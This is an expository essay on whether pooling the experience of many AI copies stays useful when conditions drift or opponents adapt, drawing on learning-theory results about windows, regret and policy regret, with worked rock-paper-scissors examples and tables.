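# Whether pooled learning keeps its value against opponents that adapt

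## Pooled learning and opponents that adapt

Pooled learning means combining the experience of many copies of a system so that every copy acts on all of it. The copies are running instances that share a policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. People also pool experience, through schools, manuals and shop talk, but they do so slowly and lose much of it because nobody can copy a colleague's knowledge directly. Software can in principle avoid this obstacle, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect major consequences, up to a strategic advantage over human rivals, but opponents in a contest also learn.

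Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts an interview podcast on AI, set out the claim at issue in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Most of the essay is sceptical that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon. Patel complained that today's language models do not get better with practice. A model may pick up his taste in prose during a session, but it loses this when the session ends, while his human editors go on improving. He put even odds on an AI learning on the job as well as a person does, for any white-collar work, by 2032. He expected a sharp break once that happens, because copies at work throughout the economy could "amalgamate their learnings", so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. He argued that such a system might soon amount to a superintelligence, even if nobody improved the underlying algorithms further.

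His later essays add detail and some doubt. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he passed on a suggestion from Beren Millidge, who also writes on AI, that specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches. He expected diminishing returns in the same essay. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

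Copies can pool what they learn through shared weights or shared memory. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour. If a developer trains the network on the experience of all copies and sends each one the update, they all change at once. With shared memory, the weights stay the same, and each copy reads notes or records that the others have left.

Patel thinks little of the notes, arguing by analogy that no sequence of written advice would let a student who has never held a saxophone play it well at the first try. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he reports the opposing view that a model able to keep months of work in view at once might not need new weights at all. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he also distinguishes updating the weights for one user from merging many diverging versions back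 into the main model, and acknowledges that the second may be technically harder. Patel's claim is therefore a forecast about a capability he treats as unfinished.

His examples are also jobs: video editing, bookkeeping, consulting. A tax form does not change because a million copies have learned to fill it in. But a lesson about an opponent (this bidder drops out early, this attacker comes in through e-mail) is true only until the opponent changes, and the opponent has a reason to change as soon as the lesson starts to hurt it. Staleness is the loss of a lesson's value because conditions or opponents have changed since somebody learned it. A large pool can make staleness worse if a million old observations of an abandoned habit outweigh a handful of new ones, but it can also help, since a million copies will probably notice a change sooner than one would. Much depends on the adaptation lag,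 the time between a change in one side's behaviour and the other side's effective response.

### Fixed worlds, drifting worlds and opponents that react

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most algorithms for reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) assume a fixed world, where the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of success. In such a world, past experience is a fair sample of the future, so old data are as good as new. Even the millionth copy's reports do no harm, though they may add very little.

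Drift is change over time in the conditions that produce the learner's data, whatever its cause. In the milder case, conditions change independently of the learner, as when parts wear out, prices move or a legislature amends the tax code. Old lessons then lose value at a pace the learner does not affect. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes a method for this case that chooses which stored experiences to reuse, partly by how much the environment has changed. On four simulated control tasks whose conditions changed during training, the method improved results by 11.54% over the best earlier ways of choosing. This case also includes oblivious opponents, whose behaviour may change but does not depend on the learner's actions. An example is a player who follows a list of moves written the week before.

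An adaptive opponent's behaviour depends on what the learner has done so far. A policy that looked excellent in past data may fail because the copies began to use it and the opponent adjusted to it. From the data alone, this can be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift or the learner's own mistakes. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, note that a learning agent cannot tell whether a change in its reward came from its own action or from something the opponent was trying out.

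### Rock-paper-scissors and the basic terms

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to illustrate the remaining terms exactly. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gains a point, the loser loses one, and a tie scores nothing. This makes it a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The table shows the points for the player who chooses the row.

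| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

"Always play paper" is a policy, and so is "play each move a third of the time, at random". The best response to an opponent's policy is the policy that earns the most against it. Against a player who always plays paper, the best response is to always play scissors, which wins every round.

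An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. The value is what each side can secure under perfect play, and it is zero here because both players have the same options. The even mix secures this value because, whatever the opponent does, an average of a third of the rounds are wins, a third are losses and a third are draws. Yang and Wang observe that the even mix is also the only equilibrium of this game.

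Exploitability measures how much more a best-responding opponent wins against a policy than it would against perfect play. In the notation of *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), the exploitability of player 1's policy σ₁ is

ε₁(σ₁) = b₂(σ₁) − v₂*

where b₂(σ₁) is player 2's pay-off from a best response to σ₁, and v₂* is player 2's pay-off at equilibrium. For "always paper" that is 1 − 0 = 1 point a round, the worst possible figure. For the even mix it is zero, so no opponent can exploit it.

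Most real players fall in between. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) considers an opponent who played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If those are the true frequencies, scissors earns 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 points a round, paper earns 0.10 and rock loses 0.45, so the opponent's exploitability is 0.35. A learner that always answers with scissors has a counter-strategy, a policy that profits from a particular opponent's habit. But it has also replaced a policy that nobody could beat with one whose exploitability is 1. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents in games with hidden information, describes the same trade-off in general terms: equilibrium play is safe but wins less than it could, and a best response can be highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

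Pooled data can mislead even when nobody is reacting. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* also considers an opponent who repeatedly plays rock, paper and scissors in that order. If the cycle continues, each move will make up about a third of the tally, just as it would in the even mix, so a pool that merges only tallies will find nothing to exploit, however many it merges. A single copy that kept the order of play could win every round.

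General skill is ability that improves results against nearly all opponents. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because it involves almost no general skill, so nearly everything worth learning about an opponent is a habit that the opponent could drop. Human players do have habits. According to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), people play the game competitively because they cannot choose truly at random, their past matches can be studied, and their bodies may reveal their next move.

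Learning theorists usually score a learner by its regret: its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed action in hindsight, with the opponent's moves held as they were. The last condition matters a great deal once the opponent reacts. Suppose an opponent always plays the move that beats the learner's previous one, and the learner always plays paper. From the second round on the opponent plays scissors and wins. In hindsight "always rock" would have beaten all those scissors, so the regret is two points a round. But had the learner really played rock throughout, the opponent would have answered with paper, and the learner would have lost just as often. Policy regret counts how the opponent would have reacted, and measured against "always rock" it is about zero. (A learner that worked out the opponent's rule could win every round by playing one step ahead, so a lesson about how an opponent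 adapts may outlast a lesson about what it plays.)

*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) tested standard learning algorithms in the game against an opponent that always best-responds. Thompson sampling, which picks each action roughly in proportion to its estimated probability of being the best, lost heavily. Exp3, which has a proven limit on its regret, settled towards the even mix against the same opponent, but not when trained against a copy of itself.

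### When the other players are learning too

Researchers who train several learning agents together call the resulting problem non-stationarity. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) explains it with the same game. Agent 1 develops a preference for paper. Agent 2 learns this from the history of play and shifts to scissors. As agent 1 sees more scissors, it changes its policy too, and the two can keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

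The rules of rock-paper-scissors never change, but the results of an agent's action depend on what everyone else does, so the same action can lead to different results as other agents adapt. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change because another agent has updated, even if its own policy and the environment stay the same. The mathematical guarantees that single-agent algorithms will settle on a good policy assume that this does not happen.

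Adaptation by opponents most directly reduces the value of stored experience. Many learning systems use experience replay, which means they keep a memory of past situations, actions and rewards and train repeatedly on samples from it. Replay is a kind of pooling across time. When the other agents are learning, each entry describes opponents or partners as they were before they changed, and Yang and Wang warn that the samples can quickly become outdated.

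Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters in one setting. They trained teams of three or five marines in the video game StarCraft to fight an equal number of enemy marines. A separate agent controlled each marine, saw only the part of the map around it, and treated its teammates as part of the environment. The agents shared one reward, based on damage done to the enemy and on the team's health at the end. They began by acting at random and did so less and less over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes. Early entries in the memory therefore showed teammates behaving very differently from how they behaved later.

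Earlier researchers had kept the memory short or switched it off because they worried about such entries. Foerster and colleagues compared agents with no replay against agents with naive replay, which samples old and new experience alike. Naive replay did better for both team sizes and both types of network, so the variety of the old data helped more than its inaccuracy hurt. Agents without a memory fitted too closely to what they had done recently, and their estimates for situations they had stopped visiting became inaccurate.

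They then tried two remedies for the inaccuracy. One weighted each old entry by the probability that the teammates would act that way now, divided by the probability when it was recorded. The other added a "fingerprint" to each entry, giving the training episode and the degree of randomness at the time, so that the network could learn what the world had looked like at each stage. The weighting helped slightly, and only in networks that see one moment at a time. The fingerprint greatly improved results in those networks, though Papoudakis and colleagues, summarising the work two years later, credit the weighting with the gain. Foerster and colleagues plausibly suggest that the fingerprint worked better because it lets the network keep all the old data and interpret it correctly, whereas weighting in effect discards most of it. In the three-a-side battles, neither remedy helped networks that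 follow a whole sequence of moves, apparently because a teammate's random moves already identify an episode as an early one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls replay more dangerous with many agents than with one, and still recommends the fingerprint as a way to reduce the problem.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about contests. First, the agents who changed were teammates. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, which attacked the same way throughout. Nobody stood to gain from making the memory wrong, so the experiment provides no evidence about opponents who would try to. Second, the memory held only one team's own past and did not merge reports from many separate copies. The experiment is still good evidence that partly obsolete experience can be worth keeping, and it counts against Yang and Wang's suggestion that non-stationarity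 disappears when all agents share the same interest.

### Theory, experiments and historical records

A theorem can set a limit that no amount of data will change. The even mix doesn't lose on average to any opponent, however clever, but only under the stated assumptions, and few conflicts have rules that fit in a three-by-three table. Experiments can isolate a cause, as when Foerster and colleagues trained the same team with and without a memory and changed nothing else, but they did this in a small artificial world with a scripted enemy.

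Historical records of security firms, traders or armies cover real institutions whose opponents had strong reasons to adapt, but they rarely isolate the effect of pooling. An army that starts to circulate its lessons usually also gets new equipment and new commanders in the same year, and there is no similar army without circulated lessons to compare it with.

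## How much extra copies help when conditions drift

When drift does not depend on the learner, the learner only has to choose its window, the stretch of recent past it learns from. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, divide the resulting error into statistical error, which arises because a few recent examples may be unrepresentative by chance, and drift error, which arises when older data describe conditions that no longer hold. A longer window reduces statistical error but tends to increase drift error.

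*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) uses records of emergency visits in New York City to decide how many nurses a hospital should schedule each week. Uncritically using data from more than six months back doubled costs compared with using only the previous week's data.

### The bound for a single learner

Suppose a learner receives one example per period and uses the latest r. Leaving out constants, Mazzetto and Upfal give this upper bound on its error:

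error ≤ √(v/r) + rD

The error is how much more often the learner's chosen rule goes wrong than the best candidate rule under today's conditions. The complexity of the family of candidate rules is v, which for yes-or-no classification is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The drift, D, is the most that any candidate rule's error rate can change from one period to the next.

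This way of measuring drift comes from *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012). Earlier theorists compared the whole distribution of the data before and after a change. That measure can be large even when learning is easy, because it includes changes that don't affect any rule's performance.

The best window is of order (v/D²)^(1/3) periods, which gives an error of order (vD)^(1/3). Mohri and Muñoz Medina recount that Long first showed an error of this order to be achievable, and that Barve and Long proved it could not be improved in general. Under steady drift, this error persists however long one collects data, because old data lose their value as new data arrive. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, contrasts this with a fixed world, where error goes to zero as examples accumulate.

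### Adding copies

Now let M copies each contribute one independent example per period. A window of r periods then holds Mr examples, and the bound becomes

error ≤ √(v/(Mr)) + rD

Mazzetto and Upfal do not cover this case. The figures below extend their upper bound by simple arithmetic, with every constant set to one, so the ratios are more meaningful than the absolute values.

Lengthening the window by one period reduces the statistical term by about ½√(v/M) · r^(−3/2) and adds D to the drift term. The best window is where the two are equal:

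r = (v/(4MD²))^(1/3)

At that point the statistical error is exactly twice the drift error, and the total is

error = 3(vD/(4M))^(1/3)

For one copy, this matches Mohri and Muñoz Medina's formula with their constants also set to one, except that theirs has an extra D because they judge the rule in the period after the last example.

The table shows this calculation for v = 10 and D = 0.001. This value of D means that no rule's error rate changes by more than a tenth of a percentage point per period.

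| Copies | Best window (periods) | Examples used | Error bound | Gain over one copy | Gain without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 136 | 0.41 | – | – |
| 100 | 29 | 2,900 | 0.088 | 4.6-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000 | 14 | 13,600 | 0.041 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 million | 0.0041 | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |

When conditions drift, a thousand copies reduce the error tenfold, compared with about 32-fold over the same period without drift. Halving the error takes eight times as many copies instead of four. The drift rate D and the number of copies M enter the formula only as the ratio D/M, so halving the drift rate reduces the error as much as doubling the number of copies.

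This is a smaller benefit than Patel's picture of amalgamated learning suggests, but drift also gives pooling a value that it lacks when conditions are fixed. Under fixed conditions, one copy can collect as much data in a thousand periods as a thousand copies collect in one. With the drift assumed in the table, a single copy's bound stays at 0.41 no matter how long it runs, and only more data per period can lower that bound.

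Huang and Wang's results support the extension. They let the learner draw B examples in each period, which is mathematically the same as B copies drawing one each. Their bound, averaged over a long run, contains a term of order (dD/B)^(1/3), where d is the number of quantities the learner must set. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, as long as drift is not too fast for the size of the batch. If d replaces v, the table's rows for one copy and a thousand copies meet that condition, but the row for a million does not.

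The cube root applies when losses grow in proportion to the size of a mistake. Huang and Wang also study problems in which the loss grows roughly with the square of the mistake, so small mistakes do very little harm. The comparable term then falls with the two-thirds power of B, so a thousand copies would reduce it a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold without drift.

*Beyond Aggregate Drift* (Dorn, Vishovan and colleagues, October 2026) reaches a similar result for federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train one model together. It analyses participants whose data arrive at different rates and drift at different speeds. If all M participants are alike, the main term in the paper's bound shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/3), the same cube root.

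### Larger pools should forget sooner

The best window shrinks as the pool grows. A thousand copies should look back 14 periods, compared with 136 for a single copy, which still gives them a hundred times as many examples. If they kept the 136-period window, their statistical error would almost vanish, but the drift error alone would be 0.136 and the total about 0.144, three and a half times the total error with the 14-period window. A developer who scales up a pool without shortening its window loses much of the benefit.

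A single window for the whole pool may also be wrong if its members face different conditions. Dorn and colleagues give each participant its own window, longer where data are noisy or scarce and shorter where conditions change quickly. They tested this on simulated temperatures based on ten Decembers of records from three American weather stations. The method set a window of 0.56 hours for a desert station and 1.28 hours for a maritime station, and used the full history for a station in polar night. The separate windows reduced the error by 52% compared with the best single window found by tuning. In July, when the stations' daily cycles were more alike, the reduction was 11%.

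The advantage depended on knowing how fast conditions changed. When Dorn and colleagues replayed real Decembers in chronological order, separate windows based on the usual daily cycle did worse than a tuned single window every year. Weather that persisted for days had added drift that the estimates did not include.

Some local changes should not make the pool discard its data. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026) considers a network of agents that must settle on one common choice, such as a price for all regions. One region may move towards an option while another moves away from it, leaving the best common choice unchanged. A pool that discards its data at every local change will keep relearning the same answer. Peng's method takes fresh and equal samples from all agents, and it switches only if the combined comparison shows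 that a different choice has become best. This is sensible when all agents have to act alike, but copies that can respond to their own surroundings would still benefit from knowing about the local changes.

### Delay and faster drift

Lessons also take time to reach the copies. Someone has to collect the reports, train on them, test the result and send it out. If this takes L periods, even the newest lesson is L periods old when a copy first acts on it, and the bound becomes

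error ≤ √(v/(Mr)) + rD + LD

M does not appear in the last term, so extra copies do not reduce it. The delay also matters more as the pool grows, because the other error shrinks. With the table's figures, a delay of 41 periods adds a tenth to a single copy's error but doubles the error of a thousand copies. For a million copies, a delay of four periods doubles it.

The bound of Dorn and colleagues has a term of this kind: the drift rate multiplied by the sum of the time needed to compute an update and the interval between updates. They point out that the computing time includes several rounds of messages if participants exchange only intermediate results, but only one if they all send their raw data.

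Two lower bounds prove, in related settings, that some loss is unavoidable, which an upper bound cannot do. Huang and Wang consider conditions that go through J phases. For a broad class of problems, they prove that the worst-case total loss is at least of order J(d/B + 1), or the most a learner could lose over the whole run if that is smaller. More examples per period reduce d/B, the loss from relearning. The 1 remains because nobody has data about a new phase during its first period. Peng proves a similar result for agents that pass messages through a network. Each time the best common choice changes, every agent loses an amount proportional to the time information takes to travel, even though averaging over N agents reduces the statistical error by a factor of √N.

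The calculations so far assume that the speed of drift doesn't depend on the size of the pool. If drift speeds up in proportion to M, then D/M stays the same and the gain from pooling disappears. A hundred copies facing drift a hundred times as fast would have an error of 0.41, the same as a single copy, and their best window would be 1.4 periods. Beyond about 136 copies, the best window would be shorter than one period. That is impossible if data arrive once a period, so the error would rise above the single copy's. Any delay in deployment would also add more error, since LD grows with D.

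Intermediate cases are less severe. If drift grew with the square root of M, a thousand copies would still reduce the error about threefold. An opponent might change faster because more copies are studying it, unlike the weather.

### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The formulas for the best window require D, which a learner seldom knows. Whether a method could do without it was an open problem until Mazzetto and Upfal solved it with an algorithm that never estimates D. It works in four steps:

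1. Start with a window of one example, the most recent.
2. Compare the latest r examples with the latest 2r. For each candidate rule, calculate the error rate on both sets, and find the rule for which the two rates differ most.
3. If even this difference is within a margin that chance could explain, double the window and go back to step 2. The margin is four times a high-probability limit on the statistical error from r examples.
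4. If the difference exceeds the margin, or too few examples are left to double again, stop and learn from the latest r.

While the old and new data agree, doubling the window reduces statistical error by at least as much as it could add in drift error. Once they disagree, conditions must have changed noticeably within the last 2r examples, and every longer window would include that change too. The algorithm can still stop too early or too late, but Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, its error bound is within a constant factor of the best window's. The factor in their proof is just over twenty, so the guarantee describes how error scales but is of little use for predicting performance in any particular case.

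For yes-or-no classification, the learner can carry out step 2 by reversing the labels on the newer half of the 2r examples and training one classifier on all of them. If some rule fits both the older half and the reversed newer half, the two halves contradict each other. For many useful families of rules, however, finding the exact best fit takes too much computation, and an approximation weakens the guarantee. The algorithm must also be given the complexity v in advance. Mazzetto later removed this requirement for the task of estimating how often each of a set of outcomes occurs, such as purchases from a retailer whose range of products keeps changing.

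Testing the data also has an advantage over setting the window from D because the term rD assumes the worst case, in which every change takes conditions further from where they were. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which conditions change by D every period but keep reversing, so past conditions are never more than D away from present ones. A learner that sets its window from D would discard good data that the doubling algorithm keeps. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (2025) also models conditions that can return to earlier states, as the seasons do. In an experiment by Dorn and colleagues with synthetic patient records, tuning kept the entire history for paediatric and primary-care clinics, where drift was seasonal, although their formula would have discarded the older part.

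Huang and Wang use a related procedure they call "expansion until proven guilty". It tests whether the decision based on a longer window does significantly worse on recent data than the decision based on a shorter one. On five years of weekly New York emergency visits, it had lower costs than all seven fixed windows they tried. On daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, it did about as well as the best fixed window, which was 30 days. That is a good result, because nobody would have known beforehand to pick 30 days.

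Both methods suit large pools. With more examples per period, chance is less likely to produce a disagreement of a given size, so the test detects smaller changes and the pool stops using old data sooner. Mazzetto and Upfal add that a learner with several examples from each period can also estimate the drift directly, which is impossible with only one.

### Assumptions that fail in a contest

All these gains depend on each copy reporting something new. Mazzetto and Upfal assume independent examples, and Peng notes that averaging over N agents reduces error by a factor of √N only because their noise is independent. Copies with the same policy are likely to make the same mistakes, and if they all meet the same few opponents, they will mostly collect the same information.

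Even a slight correlation between reports limits how much extra copies help. Suppose any two reports from the same period have a correlation of 0.01. By the standard formula for the variance of an average, a thousand such reports are worth only about 91 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 100 independent ones. In the example above, a thousand copies would then have an error of about 0.09 instead of 0.041, and going from a thousand copies to a million would barely help.

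The other assumption is that drift doesn't depend on what the learner does. Dorn and colleagues fix the whole path of changing conditions before the learner sees any data, and Peng's agents also face rewards whose averages follow a path set in advance. The path may be as unfavourable as the drift limit allows, so these results cover oblivious opponents within that limit, but not adaptive ones. An adaptive opponent also need not change gradually. A rock-paper-scissors player can switch from always paper to always rock between two rounds, which turns the pool's best answer, scissors, into a certain loss. D is then large just when what the pool has learned is working well, and it depends partly on how the copies have been playing.

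## What theory says about opponents that react

The closest theoretical result on pooling against an adaptive opponent is in *Federated Online and Bandit Convex Optimization* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In its setup, several machines each choose an action in every round and then suffer a loss set by an opponent. The opponent knows the machines' algorithm and everything they have done so far, but not the random numbers they are about to draw. From time to time, the machines can exchange what they have learned. If each machine finds out enough about its own losses, these exchanges do not improve the worst-case guarantee.

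### Many machines facing one unpredictable loss

In this model an action is a list of d numbers, such as the settings of a bidding program. After each round, a machine receives the gradient of its loss, which describes how the loss would have changed if it had adjusted each setting slightly. The score is the average regret per machine and round, which is how much more the machines lost than if they had all used the single best fixed action in every round.

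Patel and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case average regret is of order

GB/√T

Here G is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the action, and T is the number of rounds. The comparison covers every fixed action within a distance B of the origin. The formula does not include M, the number of machines. If G and B are both 1, and ignoring constants, the regret after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 per round, whether there is one machine or a million. Halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds.

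One half of the proof establishes the upper limit. Each machine works alone and uses online gradient descent, which means that after every round it moves its action a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A single machine doing this was already known to keep its regret to order GB/√T against any opponent, so the average regret of M machines that never communicate has the same limit.

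The proof that no method can do better uses an opponent that tosses d fair coins in each round, one for each setting. Heads means that raising the setting increases the loss, and tails means that raising it reduces the loss by the same amount. Every machine faces the same tosses. Any action chosen before the toss has an expected loss of zero, so past rounds are no help in choosing one. But over T rounds the numbers of heads and tails for each setting typically differ by about √T, and a fixed action that suits the surplus would have done better. Its advantage is about GB/√T per round, which is every machine's regret. Each machine can already work out all the coins from its own gradient, so pooling the observations of all M machines adds no information.

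This opponent does not react to anything. The proof needs only an unpredictable opponent, and the theorem also covers adaptive opponents because they are free to ignore the learner. *Federated Online Prediction from Experts with Differential Privacy* (2024) similarly proves that when participants choose among experts' advice under privacy constraints, collaboration does not in general speed up learning, even when the adversary is oblivious.

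The machines' regret also comes from comparing them with an action that won by luck. Their expected loss against the coin-tossing opponent is zero, and nobody could have identified the winning action in time. The theorem therefore limits what pooling can guarantee in the worst case, but does not predict how much pooling will help against a particular opponent. Few real opponents are as unpredictable as a fair coin. People have habits, and software often follows rules that an observer can work out. Machines can learn these habits and rules, and a pool may learn them sooner.

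Pooling does help in the stochastic case, where each machine draws its losses independently from a fixed distribution. Over T rounds, M machines then draw MT different samples instead of T. The previous section's calculations, in which conditions drift regardless of the learner, rely on the same independence. Patel and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that an adversary can give every machine the same loss in every round, which cannot happen when the machines draw independently.

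In a contest, then, how much copies gain from pooling depends heavily on whether they meet the same moves. A thousand copies in separate matches, against opponents that randomise separately, see a thousand different draws and can learn the opponents' habits much faster than a thousand copies bidding in one auction, which all face the same rival bid.

### When copies see only their own results

Machines often get much less information than a gradient. A bidder may see what it paid but not what another bid would have cost. This is called bandit feedback, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees only the result of the lever he pulled.

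In Patel and colleagues' method, each machine estimates the gradient from a single loss value. It shifts its action in a random direction and records the loss, and a high loss counts as evidence against that direction. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, and the upper bound on its variance grows with the square of d. Pooling helps even if every machine faces the same loss function, because the machines try different directions and their errors partly cancel.

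For losses that are linear in the action, and machines that communicate after every round, their upper bound on the average regret is of order

GB/√T + GBd/√(MT)

A machine working alone has a regret of order GBd/√T. If machines communicate less often, the bound gains two further terms, but the term containing M dominates once d exceeds roughly M√(T/R), and the regret is then of order d/√(MT), leaving out G and B. Suppose 100 machines exchange results once every 100 rounds. Pooling then reduces the regret about tenfold when there are more than 100 × √100 = 1,000 settings. A smaller benefit begins at about √(T/R), or ten settings.

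The first term in the formula does not shrink as M grows, and the coin-tossing argument shows that no method can remove it. Pooling can therefore make up for each copy's narrow view, but the guarantee cannot fall below what a single copy with full information could achieve. With communication after every round, the two terms are equal when M = d², so adding copies beyond that gains little. For ten settings, that is 100 copies. A million copies would be worthwhile only for problems with about a thousand settings or more.

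*On the Necessity of Collaboration for Online Model Selection with Decentralized Data* (2024) finds the same division in a related problem. Collaboration can reduce the part of its regret bound that comes from estimating gradients, but not the part that comes from exact gradients. Patel's doctoral thesis, *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025), retains both parts of the 2023 result.

Partial information also adds less regret if a machine can test two actions against the same loss. The regret then grows with √d instead of d, whether machines learn alone or pool what they learn. A company can sometimes do this by running two versions of an advertisement side by side, but a general cannot repeat a battle to test a second plan.

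### Counting how the opponent would have reacted

All these results use ordinary regret, which assumes the opponent would have made the same moves if the learner had acted differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this measure loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts. An algorithm can have low regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad, since then no alternative looks better.

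They propose policy regret, in which the comparison includes the opponent's reactions:

policy regret = learner's total expected loss − total loss from playing the best fixed action from the start

Against an oblivious opponent, the two measures are the same.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that inflicts a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner opened with a particular action, and no loss otherwise. If the learner opens with that action with probability p, its expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while any other opening would have led to no loss. Its policy regret therefore grows linearly with T, so the average per round never approaches zero. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its actions after the first round didn't affect its losses.

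Whether a pool could avoid this loss depends on how the copies meet their opponents, which the proof does not cover. If each copy faced a separate opponent of this kind and the copies started one after another, the first could take the loss and the others could learn from it and open differently. If the copies all started at once, or the opponents shared a memory, the pool would learn too late to avoid the loss.

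The outlook is better if the opponent's memory is bounded, so that its behaviour depends only on the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt an existing algorithm to such an opponent:

1. Divide the T rounds into batches that are longer than m.
2. Let the algorithm choose one action at the start of each batch, and repeat it throughout the batch.
3. At the end, give the algorithm the average loss for the batch, as if it had played a single round.

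The learner's actions before a batch affect only the first m rounds of that batch. After that, the opponent responds as it would if the learner had always played the current action. Longer batches waste fewer rounds on this transition, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn.

For an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows with √T, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret grows with T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that means about 10,000 batches of 100 rounds. If constants are ignored, total policy regret is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret. This is 0.01 per round, and it falls towards zero as the contest gets longer. The constant grows in proportion to m + 1, so regret is higher against opponents with longer memories. The method requires the learner to keep the same action for a whole batch, contrary to the usual advice to update a pool as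 quickly as possible, because a learner that changes its action every round never sees how the opponent would settle in response to any one action.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that keeping ordinary regret low can conflict with keeping policy regret low. In their example, the opponent remembers the learner's last two actions. If those two actions were the same, the learner earns ½ for repeating the action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns nothing. The learner's best course is to repeat one action forever. But switching would have earned 1 in any round, so its ordinary regret grows by ½ per round. Any learner that keeps its ordinary regret low against this opponent must therefore have high policy regret.

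They argue that such opponents are unusual in practice, because most try to do well for themselves rather than to make a learner do badly. If both players use learning algorithms with low ordinary regret, and neither algorithm changes much in response to a few recent moves, both players also have low policy regret. Several standard algorithms are stable in this way. A rival that learns gradually therefore threatens a pool's guarantee less than one that changes abruptly after a particular move.

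Both forms of policy regret compare the learner with a fixed action, which is a weak standard if the best plan responds to the opponent. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure that also lets the comparison strategy react to the history of play. The paper limits the players' memory and requires them to behave similarly after similar histories.

### Learning the opponent's rule of reaction

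Some of the most encouraging results concern an opponent that reacts by a fixed rule. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies multi-step games in which neither player sees the full situation, as in cyber-defence or trading. The opponent chooses its policy for each episode by applying the rule to the learner's last m policies, and a small change in how the learner appears to behave produces only a small change in the response.

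Under these conditions, Arora proves that an algorithm can achieve policy regret that grows with √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a given game. The algorithm finds models of the game and the opponent that fit the data, and adopts the policy with the highest expected return under the most favourable of them. It keeps this policy for an epoch, whose maximum length doubles each time, but ends the epoch early if the data refute its model. This gives the opponent time to settle without keeping a policy that has clearly failed.

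Arora also proves that no algorithm can avoid regret of this order, even against a fixed opponent with no memory. So in the long run, most of the unavoidable regret comes from learning the game, and the opponent's memory adds only a term that grows with m log T. The method also works if the influence of old moves on the opponent decays geometrically instead of ending after m episodes.

The mathematics separates how the world works from how the opponent responds. This is useful for pooling, although Arora considers only one learner. If many copies faced opponents that reacted by the same rule, their reports would all describe that rule, which would stay the same while the opponents' moves changed. A pool could probably learn the rule sooner than one copy. The result does not cover an opponent that notices this and adopts a new rule, and it requires observations that reveal enough about the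 hidden situation.

### The inertia of pooled history

Many learning algorithms add up what each action would have earned in the past and favour the one with the highest total. If the opponent changes its behaviour so that another action becomes better, the algorithm won't favour that action until its total is the highest.

Suppose a learner always chooses whichever of two actions, A or B, has the higher total score so far. At first, A earns 1 point per round and B loses 1. After 1,000 rounds, A's total is 1,000 and B's is −1,000. The opponent then changes its behaviour, and the pay-offs reverse. Each round after that narrows the gap of 2,000 by 2, so the learner keeps choosing A, and losing a point each time, for another 1,000 rounds.

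With a window of 50 rounds, the gap is at most 100. Each contrary round replaces an old observation in favour of A with a new one in favour of B, which narrows the gap by 4. The totals are level after 25 rounds.

| Learner | Gap before the change | Narrowing per round | Rounds until level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, all history | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 100 copies, all history | 200,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
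| 1 copy, 50-round window | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| 100 copies, 50-round window | 10,000 | 400 | 25 |

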